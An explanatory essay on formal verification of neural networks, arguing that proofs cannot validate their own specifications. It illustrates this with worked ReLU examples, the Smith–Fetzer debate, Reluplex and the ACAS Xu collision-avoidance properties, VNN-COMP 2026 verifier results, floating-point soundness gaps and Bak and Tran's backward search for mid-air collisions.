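# Formal verification of neural networks and why a proof cannot validate its specification

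## What does a proof about a system establish, and what does it leave open?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. It dates to the 1940s, when Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, and chip designers now use it routinely. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, and in 2024 one group proposed it as a route to guarantees about advanced AI. Unlike testing, a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. But someone must first write the requirement, and the proof does not show that it is the right one.

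### Three inputs and a verdict

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verification problem as having three inputs. The system model, S, is a mathematical description of the thing being verified, such as a program or a neural network. The environment model, E, describes the system's surroundings, such as which sensor readings can occur or how an aircraft moves when it turns. The specification, Φ (phi), is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A program called a verifier works out whether S, placed in E, satisfies Φ. If it does, the result is a proof. If it does not, the result is usually a counterexample, which is an input or course of events in which S violates Φ.

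Testing examines a system on only some inputs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, criticized this approach in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), comparing trying out a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers.

Neither activity settles whether Φ was worth satisfying. Engineers call that check validation. It examines whether the specification, and the system built to it, serve the purpose people have in mind, whereas verification compares a system with a specification. The software engineer Barry Boehm posed a question for each in 1984. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

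### A network small enough to prove by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of nodes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a node as a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number (a weight), adds the results and another fixed number (a bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

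Take a network with one input x and two such nodes. The first node has weight 1 and the second has weight −1. Both biases are zero, and the output y is the sum of the two nodes:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the specification is that y = x for every x from 0 to 1. Any x in that range is at least 0, so max(0, x) = x, and −x is at most 0, so max(0, −x) = 0. Therefore y = x + 0 = x. The argument used nothing about x except its range, so it covers every number in the range.

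To see what a test would have missed, add three more nodes that together contribute this to the output:

1000 × [max(0, x − 0.501) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5015) + max(0, x − 0.502)]

The extra term is zero everywhere except between 0.501 and 0.502, where it rises to 0.5 and falls back. An engineer who tests 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 will see 1,001 right answers, but at 0.5015 the enlarged network returns 1.0015. Nobody could prove that this network meets its specification, and a verifier that searched the whole range would return a counterexample between 0.501 and 0.502.

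In an invented example, the two-node network from earlier has the job of copying a steering correction, with positive numbers for right and negative numbers for left. When the correction is −0.5, a moderate turn to the left, the first node gives 0, the second gives 0.5, and the car steers right. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the specification left out negative inputs. Adding to E the assumption that only numbers from 0 to 1 ever arrive would have moved the mistake into E, because negative numbers do arrive.

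With two nodes, anyone can see the trouble by looking at the formula, but with slightly larger networks this is no longer possible. Bollig describes a network with three hidden nodes that returns the larger of two numbers, and another of the same shape with less tidy weights. The second network returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Perhaps somebody meant it to approximate the maximum, but we cannot tell from the weights. With an image classifier, even writing the specification is a problem. Someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that a person who could do that would probably not need the network.

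### Why the proof cannot vouch for its specification

The steering mistake does not depend on the network being small. A proof establishes that a system S, placed in an environment E, satisfies a specification Φ, where all three are formal objects. Changing the specification can change the verdict even if the network stays the same. The two-node network satisfies "y = x for every x from 0 to 1" but not "y = x for every x from −1 to 1". Both verdicts are correct, but neither is evidence about which specification a steering system needs, because verification takes the specification as given.

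Engineers can check Φ by writing a broader statement, Ψ, and trying to prove that any system satisfying Φ also satisfies Ψ. If the steering engineers had tried to derive "the output always has the same sign as the input" from their specification, they would have failed immediately and could have discovered that it didn't cover negative inputs. But this check is also verification, with Ψ in place of Φ, and somebody still has to judge whether Ψ is right. Engineers can add more statements, but people must eventually compare a formal statement with an intention, or with a fact about roads and steering columns, that nobody has written in mathematics.

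The logician J. Barkley Rosser raised the same difficulty about the definition of logical correctness when he asked how anyone would show that a precise definition is the same as the vague intuitive feeling it is supposed to match. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an early attack on program verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, uses his question as its epigraph.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made the argument for ordinary programs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). In one of his examples, a factoring program is specified to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer amends the specification to exclude 1 as an answer, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs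 satisfy their specifications. Smith thought computer scientists should say that such proofs show "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because they compare two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, and the specification is as liable to error as the program.

The factoring bug is at least easy to notice. Smith worried more about the model of the world that people use to write both descriptions. On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising moon had reflected the station's radar signals. Smith argued that there is no reason to think a prior proof of the system's correctness would have revealed the problem, because the designers had not thought of the moon and their model did not include it. In the notation above, the error was in E. Smith argued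 that simulation would not solve this problem either, because a simulator also relies on a model.

Smith's essay put the limit of verification at programs of several hundred lines, and researchers have since verified systems of tens of thousands. This does not affect Smith's argument about specifications, which never depended on program size. Smith still saw value in proofs. Constructing one forces people to set out their model explicitly, and they often find mistakes in the attempt. A counterexample can also help. Engineers who examine one and find the behaviour harmless learn that Φ is too strict, but they learn this by using their own judgement of what the system is for.

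### Fetzer's objection and the replies it drew

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection from Smith's, about the gap between the system model and the physical machine. An algorithm is a logical structure, so its properties can be proved by deduction. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and Fetzer argued that only experience can show how physical things behave. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

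*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter signed by ten researchers, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They accused him of setting up a straw man and wrote that nobody in the field claimed absolute guarantees about programs running on hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed just that.

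In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the debate and quoted Hoare's disputed claim that deductive reasoning from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician, wrote in to point out that the quotation had left out the words "in any given environment", which Hoare had used to qualify the program's execution. Those words are E, and they make a good deal of difference. Barwise replied that they still left the question open, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and a proof can apply only to the model.

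Among the other replies Barwise reports, Bevier, Young and M. K. Smith argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter. They added that denying any useful relation between the two would also make physics impossible. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. They said that the verifiers had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program works when it is only evidence that the program works.

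Barwise's own answer, that verification is applied mathematics, seems the best of them. A theorem about a model holds of the world as far as the model fits the world. Computers are easier to model accurately than most things, because people design them and understand them well. Fetzer later claimed he had always held that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, so there was less to disagree about than the tone of the letters suggests.

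Barwise saw a worse problem in showing that an algorithm suits the job. This is separate from showing that a program computes the algorithm, and it requires a model of the system's surroundings and its users. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users.

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) made a similar distinction using the example of an airport control tower. A specification can require a program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does so is a purely mathematical question about its text. If the specification also requires the aircraft to land safely, meeting it depends on sensors, radios, pilots obeying instructions and there being no aircraft outside the system. McCarthy held that a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft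 would make it possible to prove safe landing. That is true, but the proof would be only as good as the theory. McCarthy also conceded that a specification may fail to describe what the customer wanted, and recommended redundant specifications to help with this.

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on machine-checked proof, more or less thinks Fetzer was arguing against a straw man. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he writes that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. McCarthy came close to that position, since the 1989 draft says the goal of program verification is to eliminate tests on individual cases. In practice, though, verification has not replaced testing. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all verified, still test it, although its proof is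 about as strong as any for ordinary software. Part of this testing is validation, because it checks whether the interface seL4 offers to other programs is what the developers intended.

In 2019, members of a system safety mailing list were still arguing about whether program verification is possible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refuted the claim that it is impossible by noting that if a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof that a real program meets it takes one inference. The example also shows how little a proof can establish when the specification is empty. Jones (2019), in *Fetzer*, complained that verification merely compares two programs, one of which counts as correct because somebody has called it the specification. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, replied that a specification is smaller than the program, has had some checking of its own and probably contains far fewer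 errors, and that writing it exposes ambiguities in what the user asked for. Crocker's reply does not rule out an incorrect specification, but gives reasons to think errors are less likely there than in the program.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the team still found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

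None of the bugs were in the protocols, the complex rules that keep the servers in agreement, although the team looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs had worked as intended.

Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's servers needed a reliable network but exchanged updates by a method that can drop or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. In both cases, the verified code depended on a false assumption about its environment. Another of the eleven involved memory use, which the proof did not cover at all. A function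 generated from verified code ran out of memory when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

Another three bugs were in the verification tools. Two of these made the tools unsound, meaning they could report incorrect programs as verified. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it was given.

The remaining two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, an example program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived along with the post announcing it. It instead checked the post, which it had already established was there, so the check could never fail. IronFleet's server recognised duplicate requests and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch the function off, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's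 developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their understanding of the consistency property did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee, and no proof could have settled the disagreement.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to give a general rate. The team also concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults in other components the proofs relied on. It turned the seven-line experiment into a tool that disables pieces of a program one at a time and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the disabled code may be unnecessary, or the specification may omit something important, and a developer has to work out which.

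## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

The proof about the two-node network was short because the input range determined whether each ReLU was active or inactive. A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it returns zero. When the state of every ReLU is known, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard algorithms can check properties of linear functions quickly.

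Over a wider range, different inputs put the ReLUs in different states. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. A proof has to cover every combination that can occur.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. They started from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. They turned each variable into an input (1 for true, 0 for false) and each clause into the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its alternatives. This expression is 1 if any alternative is true and 0 if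 none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so an input that produces n solves the puzzle, and a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. The expression that Katz and colleagues printed for this purpose mistakenly accepts every number from 0 to 1. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero fixes this, because for x in that range it equals zero only when x is 0 or 1.

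### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier, Reluplex, that often does much better than the worst case. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. Its query combines the allowed inputs with the negation of the desired output. If the query has no solution, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It starts with all the values at zero, picks a variable that is out of bounds and moves it back in. This may push other variables out of bounds, so simplex repairs those next. The search ends when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no permitted change to the others can bring it back in.

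A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot handle it directly. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, which should satisfy f = max(0, b). During the search, the pair can temporarily violate this constraint, just as variables in simplex can temporarily violate their bounds. Reluplex later repairs the pair by changing f to match b, or b to match f. If an equation currently determines the variable that needs changing, Reluplex first rearranges the equations to free it, a step called pivoting.

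Suppose we ask whether the two-node network can produce an output from 0.5 to 1 when its input is from 0 to 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Reluplex gives each equation an extra variable that measures the difference between its two sides and must end at zero. The search then goes as follows.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
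| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The search stops at x = 0.5. If the property had been "the output stays below 0.5", this would be a counterexample.

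Reluplex found this solution without considering the active and inactive cases separately, but repairs do not always converge. After five attempts to fix the same ReLU, it splits the problem in two, assuming b ≥ 0 in one branch and b ≤ 0 in the other. A proof requires that neither branch has a solution. Reluplex avoids many splits by using the equations to tighten the bounds on its variables. In the example, x is never negative, so b₂ = −x is never positive and f₂ must be zero. If tightening pushes a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. Katz and colleagues found that it was often enough to split on about 10% of the ReLUs, because tightening then determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

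### The ACAS Xu results of 2017

Reluplex was tested on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

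Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The team also tested several general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best, Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

The team then tested ten properties. The times below leave out the queries that timed out.

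| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a fixed threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises clear of conflict | Proved on 42 | 8 |
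| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly | Proved on 42 | 3 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved on 1 | 5 |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the network advises clear of conflict | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
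| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the network advises weak left or clear of conflict | Refuted on 1 | 11 |
| 9. A nearby intruder makes the network advise strong left, even if the last advisory was weak right | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10. For a faraway intruder, the network advises clear of conflict | Proved on 1 | 6 |

Of the 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on five. Property 1 took 1.5 million case splits, a negligible fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and the counterexample to property 8 confirmed it. The team planned to fix this discrepancy by retraining the network, but decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable.

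All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns the inputs and outputs of a single run of a network. None is about collisions, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that an aircraft following the advisories would avoid one.

### Local robustness

With ACAS Xu, engineers can at least say what the right advisory is in some situations. Images are much harder to specify, so researchers usually settle for local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if it gives the same answer for every input x′ within that distance:

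if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then the network gives x and x′ the same label.

The norm ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel. This specification is easy to write because it needs only an example and a distance, but it does not require the network's answer to be right. A network that mistakes a picture of a dog for a cat can be locally robust at that picture, and a proof would then guarantee the same mistake for every picture within the chosen distance.

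Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and with radii of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At three points the network was robust at every radius. At the other two it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger radii took much longer to prove, and at one of the five points the time rose from six seconds for 0.01 to four hours for 0.1. The team expected robustness to vary between inputs and wrote that engineers would need to set acceptable thresholds individually. The proofs do not help engineers choose those thresholds.

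One could instead require similar outputs for any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space. A verifier then has to analyze two copies of the network at once over that whole space, which Reluplex could do only for small networks.

### Bounding every output at once

Most leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which computes a range certain to contain every possible output. If the specification allows everything in that range, the property is proved.

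The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose x in the two-node network now ranges from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both b₁ = x and b₂ = −x lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding them gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation treats f₁ and f₂ as independent, when they depend on the same x and cannot both be 1. Since the range extends above 1.5, the verifier can't yet prove or disprove the property.

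Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again on each. If x is from 0 to 1, then f₂ = 0, and if x is from −1 to 0, then f₁ = 0. In both branches y is at most 1. The two branches cover every input, so the property holds.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A verifier can pass a linear function of the input from layer to layer instead of two numbers. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, so f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1.

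*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called α,β-CROWN that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The line αz is a valid lower bound on max(0, z) for any α from 0 to 1, and the verifier adjusts such choices step by step to tighten the final bound. The β part adds the constraints from each split to the bound calculation. Graphics processors suit this work because they can handle many branches at the same time.

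### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. Within a benchmark, a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the queries and came first of thirteen tools with 2,344 points. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814.

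Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it beat several tools that research groups had been developing for years. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the main track and one from α,β-CROWN.

The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test. The competition used 186 queries, including the first four properties on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each query. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without branching, solved 92.

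The published results identify these queries only by number, but the numbering seems to follow the order of the properties. If so, α,β-CROWN disproved property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 2 also appears to fail on 34 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, not the 35 they reported. Either one of the 2017 verdicts was wrong or the two teams encoded the property slightly differently.

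The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). For each of 18 queries, verifiers had to determine whether changing selected parts of an image could change the network's classification. Some queries allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in all 18 cases, but each proof covers only variations on one image.

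Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark used two transformer image classifiers, each with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Its designers had shrunk and modified the classifiers to make verification feasible, and these classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range for 123 of 200 images. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. This benchmark may not expose a faulty proof, because its designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples.

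These networks are much smaller than frontier language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about 2.5 million times as many as the small transformers. Developers have trained larger models since.

The competition included a language benchmark, whose tasks were to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and to classify medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. Verifiers examined only the small network. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 1,080 queries, finding 662 counterexamples and 418 proofs. The proofs don't show whether the language model will put an unfamiliar rewording of a question inside the region they cover.

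### The network that actually runs

Most of these proofs are about functions on real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and usually round after each operation. Rounding affects both the verifier and the network.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots it measured the accumulated rounding error, and if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, it recalculated its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues wrote that these precautions increased their confidence but did not guarantee soundness. Some later verifiers always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the exact answer stays between them.

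Rounding carefully in the verifier does not account for rounding in the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic its output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof in real arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases is therefore false of the program.

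The order of additions can also change a floating-point result. Processors and software libraries differ in the order they use, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks, even those that were sound for the real-number version. The researchers think a sound verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the machine, and ideally follow the exact precision and order of operations that the deployed network uses.

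This is the gap Fetzer described between a system model and a physical machine, but mathematics can close much of it because floating-point arithmetic has precise rules. The obvious remedy is to verify the code itself, and Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples and incorrect verdicts on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

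Verifiers usually read networks in a format called ONNX. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out that ONNX has no formal definition of the function that a file represents. Their new query language at least lets users specify which type of number they mean.

Rounding also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints, so one tool's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that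 the verdict in very close cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

The organisers have no comparable check for proofs. Tools do not have to submit their proofs, and a false claim of proof is generally penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to submit their proofs.

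## Did the proved properties capture what the systems were for?

Property 2 of the ACAS Xu study required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that the property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, and later judged the behaviour acceptable. These 36 networks are used after the system has advised a turn, and they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

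The counterexamples had exposed a requirement that nobody wanted to enforce. The property defined "distant" as at least 10.6 miles away but put no limit on the intruder's direction. At the speeds it covered, an intruder straight ahead could be only about 45 seconds away, and turning seems reasonable in that case.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Property 2 fails only if all four turns score at least as well as clear of conflict, and a bias towards repeating a weak left turn explains the score of only that turn. The networks' developers may have had a further reason, but the paper doesn't give one.

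The engineers attributed the violation of property 8 to the network. The property covers an intruder behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course, 100 seconds before vertical separation is lost. After a weak left advisory, the network should advise weak left again or clear of conflict. On the counterexample it did neither and disagreed with the lookup table, so the engineers planned to retrain it. The table gave them something to compare the network with, but it came from optimising a mathematical model of encounters, so agreement with it shows the network is right only as far as the model is.

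Even some of the properties that held have little to do with avoiding collisions. Property 3, which Reluplex proved on 42 networks, concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the drone (the aircraft carrying the system). Both fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise would move the drone a little over 20 feet sideways in that time. The advisory therefore comes too late if the aircraft are at the same altitude, and is unnecessary if they will stay vertically separated for at least five more seconds, because they will have passed each other by then. The proof does rule out an absurd answer, and Katz and colleagues wanted such properties to check that advisories were consistent.

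### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the same networks against the most important requirement, that the drone never has a near mid-air collision. They defined a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet of the intruder horizontally with no vertical separation. The requirement is a closed-loop property because each advisory turns the drone, which changes the network's input a second later.

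The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A real system has to cope with delays, sensor errors and intruders that turn, so a failure under these assumptions can't be blamed on an overly harsh test.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the altitudes were converging. They then ran a search for each group.

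1. Suppose the last advisory was a strong right turn. Calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
2. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep only the ones in which they would have advised a strong right turn.
3. Repeat from the situations that remain.

If none remain, no encounter can lead to that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

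The second step needs a finite number of inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded them, at first to 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. The search therefore examined a "quantized" system, which rounds its inputs before running the networks. Whenever it found a collision, they replayed the encounter on the original system. If the original avoided the collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

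The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original system collided too. In one case, the drone, flying at 140 feet per second, turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran thought a longer range might fix this.

They were more worried by a case in which an intruder was catching up from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph), while the drone flew at 114 feet per second (78 mph). The drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path. The published starting positions imply that if it had flown straight, the two would have missed each other by about 4,250 feet. Instead, the system advised right turns for 54 seconds in a row, which turned the drone almost 90 degrees and brought it within 254 feet of the intruder.

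Developers often evaluate these systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near-collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### A proof for fast drones

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proved that the quantized system, though not the original, was safe at those speeds under the same favourable assumptions. An operator could make the proof apply to the system in use by deploying the quantized version.

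Just outside the safe range, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system, with the drone flying at 964. Limiting the intruder's speed didn't rule out collisions either, since one involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second (266 mph). A few seconds before that collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. At that point, the network's input angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

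The system's developers had evaluated it with 1.5 million simulated encounters. To see what simulation would have found, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with their altitudes converging. The same-altitude batches produced about 17 near-collisions each. The converging-altitude batches produced seven in total, so at least 93 of them had none. The simulations also missed the more surprising cases.

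| Speed in feet per second | Backward search | 150 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest drone in a collision, same altitude | 881.6 | 452.3 |
| Fastest drone in a collision, altitudes converging | 964.1 | 343.0 |
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | 390.1 | 927.6 |

This comparison is a little unfair to simulation. The developers drew their encounters from realistic distributions to estimate how often collisions would happen, whereas Bak and Tran sampled evenly across the whole operating range. A 78 mph drone probably doesn't often meet an aircraft flying close to the speed of sound, but 266 mph is an ordinary aircraft speed.

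### Why the earlier proofs still stand

The collisions don't contradict any of the open-loop proofs. None of the ten properties applies at any point in the tail chase. The drone is too slow for six of them, and the others apply only when the intruder is slower, the headings are opposite or the vertical separation is large. Even a property that did apply would constrain only one advisory at a time, but this collision took a sequence of 54, and turning right for one second is rarely dangerous by itself.

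Bak and Tran's specification is much closer to the purpose of the system, but it needs validation too. It does not cover needless turns, although the designers of ACAS X also wanted to minimise unnecessary alerts. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a near-collision could happen between two checks.

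Most of the unvalidated assumptions are in the environment model, which has a single intruder that never turns. Because these assumptions favour the system, they make the collisions more convincing and the proof less so. A more realistic model tends to limit what a proof can cover. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system that could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay but fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second.

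### Specifying a pedestrian

Engineers can define an aircraft collision by the distance between planes, but a pedestrian is as hard to define in pixels as a dog. Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They listed formal specification as one of five challenges for verifying AI, along with modelling the environment, modelling systems that learn, building tools that scale, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

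The usual substitute, local robustness, is still the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). For a pedestrian detector, a proof of local robustness shows that some kinds of tampering with a chosen photograph won't change the result. But if the pedestrian takes a step to the left, or the sun goes down, many pixels change by much more than the proof covers.

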